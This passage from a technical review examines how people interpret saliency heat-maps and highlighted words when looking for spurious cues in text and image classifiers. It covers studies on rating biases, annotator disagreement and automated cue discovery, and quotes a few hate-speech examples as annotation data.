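Capitalisation and grammatical role had no detectable effect in English. Both had an effect in a second study, in which 25 German speakers rated words in sentences that a model was supposedly fact-checking. The table below gives the shift for each property, and its last column divides that shift by 1.73, the average width of a rating step in that study.

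| Word in the German study | Compared with | Shift on the continuous scale, with standard error | Approximate rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter capitalised | Lower case | 0.41 ± 0.12 | 0.2 |
| All capitals | Lower case | 1.91 ± 0.96 | 1.1 |
| Number attached to a noun | Punctuation | 1.39 ± 0.36 | 0.8 |
| Time expression such as "today" | Punctuation | 1.70 ± 0.55 | 1.0 |

The estimate for words in all capitals is very uncertain. The grammatical differences are large, but they probably reflect the supposed task of checking facts, in which numbers and dates matter more than commas.

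In a third study, 60 new participants saw real integrated gradients scores from a sentiment classifier on another 150 review sentences. With the ordinary heat-map, word length again affected the ratings, as did how dark a word was relative to the rest of its sentence. Position in the session and sentence length had no detectable effect this time, though each participant saw only 50 sentences in this format. Apart from colour, word length was the only property that affected the ratings in all three studies.

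### Ratings mixed with opinions

One participant commented that they had rated a red full stop 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter, though they knew the AI had coloured it red. Schuff and colleagues see this as a known habit of answering an easier question in place of a harder one, where people asked what mattered to the model partly answer what would matter to them.

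The participant who rated the full stop let an opinion about how much it should matter change their rating of how much it did. Many spurious cues are neutral words, names or punctuation marks, so someone who reads heat-maps this way to find faults would tend to underrate the tokens they are looking for. In the Spielberg review, "dull" would probably seem more important than "Spielberg" even if both were coloured equally deeply.

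### The colour of the next word

Schuff's team went on to test whether the words on either side of a coloured word affect how people read it (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*). They used 150 sentences from Wikipedia and told participants that the model was separating facts from non-facts. Sixty-four people rated words with random colours, and another 36 rated words coloured by SHAP scores from a real language model.

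In one sentence about a company with headquarters "in New York since" a certain year, "New" and "York" form a phrase, but "York" and "since" are only neighbours. The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they belonged to the same smallest grammatical unit and were among the pairs that occur together unusually often.

| Neighbour of the rated word | Random colours | SHAP scores |
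|---|---|---|
| On the left, same phrase | Rating moved towards the neighbour's colour if the rated word had a middling colour | No detectable effect |
| On the right, same phrase | No detectable effect | Rating moved towards the neighbour's colour for pale words and away from it for middling ones |
| On the left, unrelated | Rating moved away from the neighbour's colour | No detectable effect |
| On the right, unrelated | Rating moved away from the neighbour's colour | No detectable effect |

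When the colours are random, a dark "New" makes a moderately dark "York" seem more important, while a dark unrelated word makes its neighbour seem less important. Jacovi and colleagues borrow an explanation from psychology, that people blend the parts of a phrase they take in as a whole but contrast items they look at separately.

The two experiments gave different results about which neighbours matter. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because SHAP scores of nearby words depend on one another, unlike random scores. The SHAP experiment also had fewer participants, which may have hidden some effects.

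The effects are probably small. Jacovi and colleagues show them only in plots, but also report F statistics, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from random variation. With random colours, F was 581 for the word's own colour, 16 for its length and at most 1.5 for a neighbour's colour.

The experiments also repeated much of the 2022 work on different text. Word length, position in the session and grammatical role affected ratings with both kinds of score, but sentence length did not. Jacovi and colleagues report that capitalisation also affected ratings with both, but their detailed SHAP results appear to give it a p-value of 0.71, which would mean no detectable effect.

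### Short cues missed and long words accused

Participants in these studies weren't looking for faults, so applying the results to annotators is an inference. Suppose an annotator flags any irrelevant word whose importance seems to be at least 5 out of 7. If "gay" and "Muslims" had the same shade, the shorter word could seem like a 4 and the longer one like a 5, so the annotator would flag only "Muslims". The pronouns "he" and "his", which helped to bias the classifier for surgeons and nurses, would be even easier to miss. An annotator might also flag a long word such as "director" as too influential when its score was modest.

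Colour affects the ratings most, so these mistakes should mostly involve words with medium shades. Annotators would probably still notice a short word in the darkest red. The drift over a session could also make an annotator ignore a word in the tenth text but flag it at the same shade in the hundredth. Giving each annotator the texts in a different order would at least prevent the same texts from always coming first.

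### Bar charts and adjusted colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried two alternatives to the ordinary heat-map. The simpler one shows each score as a bar with a fixed top and bottom, separate from the text. Every word gets the same space, so long words no longer get larger patches of colour.

The bars removed the effect of word length, but not the effects of word frequency or of a word's rank within its sentence. With bars, ratings also depended slightly on the word's position in the sentence, and they were about 0.4 points lower overall than with the heat-map. On this evidence, bars are the better choice for an annotator who worries about missing short cues, though nobody tested whether people find more of a classifier's faults with them.

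The other alternative keeps the heat-map but adjusts its colours. It uses the statistical model from the first study to predict how important each word will seem and compares this with a neutral reference:

bias = predicted rating of this word − predicted rating of a reference word with the same original score

The program makes the word paler if the bias is positive and darker if it is negative. It repeats this many times in small steps because changing one word also changes how the others rank.

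The adjustment removed between 76% and 100% of the bias in the published examples, according to the model's own predictions. It did much worse with real people. Word length still affected their ratings, though in a different pattern, and sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation had effects that were not found with the ordinary heat-map in the same study. Schuff and colleagues say the adjustment successfully countered drift over the session, because ratings stayed level. But the drift with the ordinary heat-map was not statistically significant in that study either, so there may have been little to correct.

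One possible weakness is the reference word, which was 24.6 letters long. The team fitted the model only to words shorter than 20 letters, so the model's predictions for the reference word were extrapolations.

### Three people mark the same text

Better displays can't settle which words should count. Jeyaraj and Delany (2025), in *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, trained a BERT classifier to recognise gender stereotypes. For each stereotyped text that the classifier labelled correctly, three Mechanical Turk workers highlighted the words that made them see it as a stereotype. The workers saw plain text, so heat-map colours could not have influenced them. The researchers did the same for hate speech from Stormfront and for film reviews.

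| Texts | Number | With words that at least two people chose | With words that all three chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 1,371 | 1,328 (97%) | 540 (39%) |
| Hate speech | 420 | 417 (99%) | 150 (36%) |
| Negative film reviews | 910 | 379 (42%) | 89 (10%) |
| Positive film reviews | 850 | 92 (11%) | 20 (2%) |

These counts are more useful than the averages in the paper. Jeyaraj and Delany report an average overlap of 0.57 between the words that at least two people chose and the words that all three chose. But a text with no unanimous word scores zero, and only 540 of the 1,328 texts have a unanimous word, so the average could not be above 0.41. Their other average, 0.34, is described as the overlap of a set with itself, which would always be 1.

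Jeyaraj and Delany conclude that sentiment is the most subjective of these tasks, but the length of the film reviews may better explain the disagreement. A long review contains many words of praise, so three people can each pick a few good ones without picking the same ones.

For gender stereotypes, "woman", "men", "man" and "male" made up 84% of the unanimous choices. A project that accepted only unanimous choices would keep "woman" but lose many of the words that describe the supposed trait or role. Unanimous agreement also does not prove that a classifier should rely on "woman", which is an identity term like those in the hate-speech filters.

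The annotators for REMOTE and for Wang and Culotta agreed far more often, but they only judged complaints or words they were given. When people highlight words in an unmarked text, they differ partly because some mark more than others. A project can avoid this by asking everyone about the same words.

### A majority vote that drops the insult

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines two collections of hate speech in which annotators had marked the words behind their labels. It reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, with three annotators each, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the words. In 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, it was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words. The Portuguese collection had two expert annotators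 and two possible labels, while the English one had three possible labels, so the difference can't be attributed to any one cause.

One English post calls people who support illegal immigration and Islamic refugees "idiot liberal progressives" and globalists. The annotators marked these words:

| Annotator | Label | Words marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists |
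| 2 | Offensive | immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists |
| 3 | Hate speech | illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists |

Annotators 1 and 3, who chose the same label, have an overlap of 0.83, which is the number of words both marked divided by the number that either marked. Annotator 2 has an overlap of 0.56 with annotator 1 and 0.44 with annotator 3. Annotator 2 may have read the post mainly as an insult to political opponents, and the other two may have read it as an attack on migrants and Muslims. The pattern looks more like a difference in interpretation than carelessness, though one post can't establish that.

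A majority vote keeps "islamic" and drops "idiot", the only plain insult in the sentence. A project that judged heat-maps by that vote would treat a strong colour on "islamic" as justified and one on "idiot" as an error. Keeping every word that anyone marked would retain "idiot" but give it the same weight as "islamic". Muscato and colleagues prefer to record the share of annotators who marked each word, which is 1 for "islamic", two thirds for "illegal" and one third for "idiot".

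They also trained classifiers on these shares. With one training method, the gap between the classifier's predictions and the annotators' split of votes fell from 0.180 when they used majority labels and words to 0.118 when they used shares for both (zero would be a perfect match). Accuracy barely changed. But the gap also fell to 0.131 when they kept the majority labels and chose the words at random, so most of the improvement didn't depend on people's choice of words. They ran each version with a single random seed.

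### Noise, or a different view of the task

Muscato and colleagues treat disagreement as mostly meaningful, but accept that some of it comes from mistakes, unreliable annotators or a badly designed task. They offer no test for telling meaningful disagreement from error. Some errors are obvious, such as the annotations Jeyaraj and Delany discarded because they consisted of blank spaces or fragments of neighbouring words. For less obvious cases, a project could show some texts to the same person again after a week. If the person marks different words the second time, the difference is probably noise. If two people each repeat their own choices and can give reasons, they probably understand the task differently.

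Sometimes there is no right answer about which words should count. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the highlighted words in 40 English posts. One post joked that girls joining the Boy Scouts could bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". Two people gave its highlighted words 4 out of 5 for making sense, and the others gave 3, 2 and 1. The insult depends on a stereotype about women serving men, which no individual word expresses. More annotators would not resolve this, so the project should record that the fault, if there is one, concerns the whole sentence.

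When disagreement is noise, it is useful to keep the original marks, the repeated answers, the rule for excluding people and the number it excluded. The project can then clarify its instructions, collect more answers and take a majority vote.

When people disagree about which words should count, a vote hides information that the developers need. The project should keep each person's label, marked words and reason together with the task definition they were given. Whoever is responsible for the classifier can then decide, for instance, whether a group's name should count in a post that attacks the group's supporters. The project should also record that decision and the objections to it, because a later team may want to judge the same heat-maps by a different rule.

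If one of three annotators marks a word, its share is one third whether that person was careless or was the only one who recognised an insult. Muscato and colleagues warn that imposing the majority's view can silence the people best placed to identify subtle harm. However, their own method averages across annotators, so protecting such minority judgements also requires recording who made them.

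## When the reader does not know what to look for

The nine students who searched for planted words in film reviews knew that some words in the training data were associated with one label. A developer who takes over a finished classifier usually has no such hint. The classifier could be relying too heavily on a name, a punctuation mark or the length of a text, or it may have no fault at all. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the best-controlled test of this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, but they used images rather than text. Participants who were not warned about possible cues did not firmly reject the faulty models, whichever explanations they saw.

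### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The paper's motivating example is an engineer assessing a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that it relies on a tag a hospital adds to its images. Adebayo and colleagues deliberately made networks like this by altering the training images of one class. They pasted in a small text tag, added vertical stripes, or blurred the background. They did this with hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. On the hand X-rays, the tag read "MGH" and marked children in the age group just before puberty.

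To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they took images without the cue that the network had put in some other class, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = (images that switch to the cue's class) / (all images tested)

If a network puts 200 untagged hands outside the pre-puberty age group, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into it, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for any cue, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The score uses only the network's outputs, so the researchers knew which networks were faulty before they drew any heat-map.

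### Comparing the maps of faulty and normal networks

Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of heat-maps with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They counted values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They used the index in three measures.

- Known-cue detection compares a spurious network's map of an image that contains the cue with an ideal map that colours only the cue. A high value is good.
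- Cause for concern compares the maps that a spurious and a normal network produce for images without the cue. A high value is bad, because nothing in the spurious network's map would alert the reader.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of images that contain the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network would look as guilty as the spurious one.

The table gives the results for integrated gradients (IG).

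| Measure | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| False alarm | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

Someone who already suspected the tag could confirm it fairly well from these maps, and the results for the stripe were similar. The blur was hard to confirm even for someone who knew about it. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, gave similar results. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, showed the tag best (0.76 to 0.88). But its maps of untagged images also differed least between spurious and normal networks, with a cause-for-concern score of 0.64 to 0.75.

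The false alarms are worse than they appear in the table. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the networks' maps of tagged images with an ideal map that colours only the tag. For plain gradients on dog images, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal networks and 0.71 for the spurious ones. A reader would therefore see the tag stand out about equally whether or not the network used it.

The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. By their own scale, however, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the spurious and normal networks produced rather different maps. There is no comparison between two normal networks, whose maps might differ just as much. In any case, a developer usually has only one network and no normal version to compare it with. Studying how people interpret the maps is a more direct test.

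### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues.

The study compared four groups of participants. The first saw SmoothGrad heat-maps. The second saw concept scores, which estimate how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears or a tag, that the user defines with example pictures. The third saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

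| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The spurious model's median rating fell below the midpoint only among people who knew about possible cues and saw concept scores. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who had not been warned.

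The ratings are slightly more encouraging. Uninformed participants with heat-maps or concept scores rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, and one point lower than the control group rated it. The paper marks these ratings as statistically significant. But a median of 3 indicates only a lack of enthusiasm, and a rating doesn't show that anyone had identified the cue. One-point differences also need some caution, because informed participants who saw no explanation rated the spurious model higher than the normal one, by 4 to 3.

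These results seem to conflict with the husky experiment, in which 25 of 27 people mentioned the snow or the background after seeing heat-maps, although nobody had told them about the snow either. But Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen the ten photographs to include a husky in snow and a wolf without it, both misclassified, and they asked directly how the classifier told the animals apart. A developer who draws a random sample does not have examples chosen this way.

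### A trained classifier as the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain the evidence even if people can't see it. They began with a weakness in the similarity measures. They constructed artificial heat-maps that behaved ideally, colouring the cue when a model used it, and others that were pure noise. Cause for concern was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so the measure could hardly distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. (Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the values seem to depend heavily on how one constructs the maps.)

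Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second classifier.

1. Train 100 networks on images with a planted cue and 100 on clean images.
2. Draw heat-maps for 70 networks of each kind and label each map "spurious" or "normal".
3. Train a classifier to predict that label from the map alone.
4. Test it on maps from the remaining 30 networks of each kind.

The Explainer Divergence Score is this classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tests used two sets of computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional shapes. The three cues were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. With Integrated Gradients (IG) maps, the scores for these cues, in that order, were 0.80, 0.83 and 0.72 on the flat shapes, and 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 on the three-dimensional ones.

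The classifier even succeeded with maps that contained no trace of the cue. For images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it, its accuracy was between 0.59 and 0.69 on the flat shapes and at least 0.98 on the three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues judge that these three-dimensional maps show no obvious sign that a person could use, but they did not test any human readers.

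Their result shows that heat-maps can carry some information about an unknown cue, but it doesn't help the engineer with the X-rays much. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose faults Cardozo and colleagues had planted and labelled, with separate sets of networks for each cue. To build the same tool, the engineer would have to decide which cue to plant, and once she had decided, she could simply add that cue to some images and watch the predictions. The results also don't show whether a classifier trained on the stripe would recognise a network that relies on the square. Even if the classifier correctly labelled her network "spurious", she still wouldn't know what the cue is.

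### How many maps it takes to meet a rare word

The closest textual equivalent of the hospital tag is a word such as "Reuters". A coloured word is easier to assess than a highlighted image region, because anyone who knows the task can read it and ask whether it should matter. With an image, the reader may have to work out whether the network responded to the outline of a dog or to the blur around it.

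Adebayo and colleagues note that a reader who wants to confirm a cue with heat-maps must look at inputs that contain it, and that the map must explain the class the cue indicates. Any map from a single-logit sentiment classifier meets the second condition, because evidence for "positive" is also evidence against "negative". But if "Reuters" pushes articles towards "finance" in a classifier with twenty topics, a map that explains why an article was labelled "sport" may not highlight the word.

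The first condition is a matter of arithmetic. If a cue occurs in a share p of texts, the probability that n randomly chosen texts all lack it is

(1 − p)^n

REMOTE's annotators labelled 212 posts for one of the two hate-speech classifiers in the study. A cue that occurs in 1% of posts would have a 0.99^212, or about 12%, chance of being absent from all 212. The next table shows the same calculation for other frequencies, assuming 17 seconds per map, the time those annotators took to read and label a post and inspect its colours.

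| Share of texts with the cue | Chance that 212 maps all miss it | Maps needed to bring this down to 5% | Time for those maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Less than 0.01% | 59 | 17 minutes |
| 1% | 12% | 299 | 1.4 hours |
| 0.3% | 53% | 998 | 4.7 hours |
| 0.1% | 81% | 2,995 | 14 hours |

The reader needs roughly 3/p maps. Rare cues are worth looking for, because actors' names in just 0.3% of the training reviews badly misled GPT-2.

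The table's figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the reader notices a cue the first time it appears. If a reader notices a coloured cue only one time in three, the chance of missing a 1% cue in 212 maps rises from 12% to 49%, and the reader needs about 900 maps to bring it down to 5%. Even this assumes that each map gives the reader an independent chance of noticing the cue, but someone who thinks it reasonable for "Oscar" to count as praise will probably think so on every map. The biases in how people read colours would cause more misses, especially for short words.

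Seeing a cue only once is also weak evidence. If a cue occurs in 1% of texts, there is a 25% chance that it appears in exactly one of 212 maps, leaving the reader no second text to check whether the classifier treats the word the same way.

Developers can improve their odds of finding a cue by choosing texts that the classifier got wrong, provided the cue causes errors in the texts they have. In the newsgroup posts, "Posting" nearly always pointed to the right label, so a sample of mistakes would have been a poor place to look for it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues attach the same condition to their method, which combines heat-maps with influential training texts. They say it uncovers cues efficiently "when a challenging validation set is available". Such a set needs texts in which the cue points to the wrong label, and these are hard to collect without knowing the cue.

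### Cues with no word to colour

More maps will not help with a cue that isn't a word. *UNMASK* (2026) defines spurious correlations in text in terms of an attribute A that need not be directly observable. A label y and a value a of the attribute form such a correlation if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

in the training data. The attribute can be a word, but it can also be the length of the text. If half of all reviews are negative but 70% of the long ones are, length is correlated with the label. *UNMASK* adds that a trained model may rely on only some of the correlations in its data, so finding one in the data does not prove that the model uses it.

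Suppose a classifier subtracts 0.01 from the logit for every word in a review. In a 200-word review, length lowers the logit by 2, more than the 1.6 that "dull" subtracted in the earlier example. But each word's share is only −0.01, so on a heat-map scaled to the strongest word, "dull" is deep red and the length effect is too pale to see. If occlusion replaces a word with a mask token that still counts towards the length, the length effect doesn't appear in the scores at all.

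A careful reader could notice missing influence by adding up the scores. With a complete method such as IG, the model's outputs determine the total. If that total is −3.6 and the coloured words account for only −1.6, the white words must contribute the other −2. Some influence is therefore spread thinly across the text, but the reader still has to guess whether it comes from length, writing style or something else.

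The effect of word order is invisible for a different reason. A map can colour two words strongly without showing that swapping them would change the label. The ordered-pair cue in the planted-cue experiments depended on word order in this way.

Overlap between two parts of a text raises a similar problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a model that checks a claim against evidence, where both mention the Rodney King riots. An ordinary heat-map might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but it wouldn't show that "Rodney" matters because the name occurs in both places. The thesis describes methods that score pairs of tokens, so that "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence share one score. Other methods score pairs of phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

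A score for each pair makes overlap visible, but even a short text has too many pairs to colour and read. Using phrases reduces the number of pairs and makes them easier to understand. In the thesis's comparison of the three formats, phrase pairs did best on most measures, but there was a trade-off between how well they agreed with human annotations and how much the model's confidence fell without the highlighted text. This matters when looking for faults, because the pairs that look most sensible may not be the ones the model depends on most.

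### Spotting a wrong prediction is a different task

Several experiments have tested whether highlighted words help people judge text classifiers, but most asked about wrong predictions rather than spurious cues. A fake-news filter that labels articles genuine because they contain the word "Reuters" relies on a spurious cue even when the label is right. The word "wonderful" is normally good evidence of positive sentiment, but a classifier that counts it as positive when it is sarcastic gives the wrong label. Someone who can reliably spot wrong predictions may therefore miss spurious cues, and vice versa.

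Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested 480 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and chose which of four ranges matched the share of earlier readers who had called each comment toxic. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their model got wrong, so that people would have mistakes to catch. The model was right only 37.5% of the time. It selected the words to highlight and then classified the comment from those words alone, so the highlights were not post-hoc.

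| What workers saw with the comment | Correct answers | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| The model's prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy, although Carton and colleagues had enough participants for an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. People tended to follow the prediction whether it was right or wrong. With highlights alone, they missed more toxic comments and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the highlighted words and neglected the rest.

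That habit could also hurt a search for cues if the attribution method leaves the responsible word white. In another version of the experiment, Carton and colleagues took highlights from a separate word-weight classifier, which did not necessarily match the model's predictions. Workers did about as well with these (51.8%) as with the model's own highlights. They seem to have used the colours as a guide to the comment, whereas a person looking for a spurious cue has to use them as information about the model.

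### Telling a worse classifier from a better one

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, set a task closer to searching for faults. They trained pairs of convolutional networks, one good and one worse, and chose texts to which both gave the same label. Participants saw the three most important words or phrases for each network and picked the more reasonable network. A correct choice scored 1 if confident and 0.5 if unsure, a wrong choice scored -1 or -0.5, and no preference scored 0.

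For Amazon reviews, the worse network had stopped training after one pass through the data, and its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better one. None of the seven attribution methods did significantly better than random highlights. The best method scored 0.07 on average, and random highlights scored 0.02. The three workers who answered each question agreed barely more than chance would predict.

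For abstracts of scientific papers, the worse network had learned each subject from a single speciality, such as quantum physics for all of physics. Its F1 was 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the better network. Phrases chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and a related method somewhat helped graduates and postgraduate students, with scores of 0.24 and 0.22 when both networks were right. Random highlights scored below zero. When both networks were wrong, no method clearly helped.

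Crowd workers did much better at this kind of choice in the newsgroup experiment, where irrelevant header words revealed the worse classifier. An undertrained network may not emphasise any words that are so clearly out of place. This fits the idea that readers recognise a fault when a strange word stands out and otherwise have little evidence to judge by, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

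Another of their tasks shows why a convincing map is weak evidence that a classifier is sound. Participants saw only the three most important words or phrases from a text and guessed the network's label. LIME did best, scoring 0.69 for the reviews and 0.70 for the abstracts, and it still scored 0.64 for both when the network's label was wrong. Yet LIME's scores for exposing the worse network were −0.02 and 0.03. Its highlights tended to make the network's label look justified whether or not it was correct, which can hide the faults a reader is trying to find.

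Some of the readers' preferences also had little to do with the networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that people favoured explanations with more highlighted text. Some participants marked a network down for highlights that spanned two sentences, even though the attribution method caused this.

### Newer evidence on highlighted text

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) helps explain why highlights so often fail to improve people's decisions. It reanalyses two experiments and estimates how much better people could do with explanations than without them. The potential gain was moderate for spotting deceptive texts but close to zero for judging sentiment, except with one type of explanation used with book reviews. People can already tell whether a review is positive, so even perfect use of the highlights would have helped them little.

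That reasoning does not apply to spurious cues. Even a skilled reader can't tell from a review's text alone that a classifier treats "Spielberg" as praise. A faithful map would show them this, so we can't conclude from poor results on sentiment decisions whether maps help people find faults.

People also seem to dislike the format. In a user study of fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) reports that the vast majority of participants rated word-highlighting negatively, although a few valued it as a quick aid. Participants asked for fewer highlights and for notes on why particular words mattered. The study collected opinions about usefulness and did not measure whether anyone could find a cue. Showing fewer highlights is risky for developers who are looking for faults, because a map that colours only the five strongest words leaves a spurious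 cue in sixth place uncoloured.

*What's the Difference?* (2025) describes an experiment better suited to this problem, although it used word lists instead of heat-maps. Participants compared two groups of short texts and wrote down any general differences. The instructions said that there might be one difference, several or none. Some participants also saw which words occurred more often in one group. A person who didn't know which participants had seen these words then judged whether each answer identified the real difference.

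Researchers could test heat-maps in the same way. They would give each participant either a clean classifier or one with a planted cue, say nothing about the type of cue, and ask for a written description of any fault. The clean classifiers would show how often people report faults that aren't there. Some planted cues should be rare and some should be attributes such as length, because testing only a frequent, strange-looking word would make the task far easier than it is for a developer with an unfamiliar model.

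## From reading maps to testing candidate cues automatically

A reader needs about 300 heat-maps to come across a cue that occurs in 1% of texts, and may still miss it. A program can check every text in a collection, so researchers have increasingly automated the search. In 2021, people still judged a list of words produced by a program. By 2026, a system could propose cues, test them and retrain the classifier without heat-maps or annotators.

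### A list of words instead of a stack of maps

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, drew up their list in three steps.

1. Score every word by how much the classifier attends to it, averaged over all the texts.
2. Score the words again on a second collection, such as restaurant reviews instead of film reviews, and favour those that matter much more in the first.
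3. Replace each remaining word with related words, and drop it if the classifier's accuracy hardly changes.

They took the scores in the first step from the attention in BERT's final layer. A rare word can get a high average score by chance, so they subtracted a penalty of λ / log(1 + c), where c is the number of times the word occurs. With λ = 4, the penalty is 5.8 for a word that occurs once and 0.9 for a word that occurs 100 times.

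The second step assumes that "excellent" should matter in any kind of review, while "Spielberg" should not help a classifier judge a restaurant. This step can wrongly flag "ambitious", which is real praise but matters mostly in film reviews. The third step should remove "ambitious" from the list of candidate cues, because replacing it with a related word should not change the label. In one complaint about a kitchen product, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the label from negative to positive, so "bread" stayed on the list. The third step can also remove a word that the classifier does over-emphasise. If a classifier treats every famous director's name as a sign of praise, replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name changes nothing, so "Spielberg" drops off the list.

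Only the last step involved people. Three Mechanical Turk workers saw each listed word in five sample sentences and answered yes or no when asked if it determined the sentiment. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that they judged spurious.

| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants | 18% | 30% | 56% |
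| Kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The workers agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 is perfect agreement). Showing the workers every sentence that contained a word, instead of five, made little difference. In a check on 25 words, the answers matched 84% of the time.

A word is a spurious cue if it doesn't determine sentiment but the classifier relies on it anyway. The percentages measure only the first condition, and a random list would also do well on that because most English words don't determine sentiment. The main evidence for the second is the attention scores, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may not reflect how a model works. Integrated gradients gave similar percentages for films and restaurants (34% and 60%), which is mildly reassuring. The workers could also be wrong, since they confirmed even "cannot" as spurious in restaurant reviews.

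In one experiment, the researchers knew in advance which words should not matter. They trained BERT to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data in which most surgeons were men and most physicians were women. Of the 12 gendered words that should have been irrelevant, six were in the program's top ten and nine in its top 50. Masking the spurious words during training reduced the accuracy gap between men's and women's biographies from 5.5 points to 0.9. However, the gap narrowed because accuracy fell from 99.5% to 92.4% for women, and it also fell slightly for men.

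A developer without a second collection can use the method in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, which compares each word's 100 nearest neighbours inside the model before and after training. "Spielberg", for example, started out near "spiegel" and "rosenberg" and ended up among words of praise. The method scores a word by how differently the classifier treats the old and new neighbours. On film-review sentences, annotators judged 53% of its top 50 words spurious, compared with 32% for the three-step list. But they also judged "not" spurious, so a higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean a better list.

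### Grouping maps that look alike

A coloured "4" that would be merely odd in one film review is a pattern when it appears in a hundred. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) group heat-maps automatically to find such patterns.

The procedure scores tokens by the L2 norm of the gradient, which did best on BERT in the planted-cue tests, and keeps the five highest-scoring tokens in each text. A standard clustering method then groups texts with similar top tokens. Two reviews whose top tokens are "4", "/" and "10" end up in the same group, even if one is about a western and the other about a musical.

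They sorted 2,500 reviews that BERT had labelled negative into five groups. In four of them, the top tokens were mostly words like "terrible" and "boring". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", because the reviews contained ratings such as "4/10". About 98% of the reviews in the fifth group had a rating, compared with at most 16% in any group from the three groupings made without attribution scores. The fifth group still contained only half of the 245 reviews with ratings, mostly because the maps of the others had at most one digit among their top five tokens. Maps made with integrated gradients worked poorly, so grouping many maps does not make up for a bad attribution method.

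The group provides a candidate cue, but someone still has to check that the classifier depends on it. Bastings and colleagues report that the phrase "7 out of 10" can be enough for a classifier to label a review positive, even after someone rewrites the rest of the review as negative.

In a collection of Wikipedia comments, the method grouped harmless comments that all began with "redirect talk:". These automatic notices made up more than 1% of the test set. A reader who saw "redirect" coloured in a single comment would probably not have investigated it.

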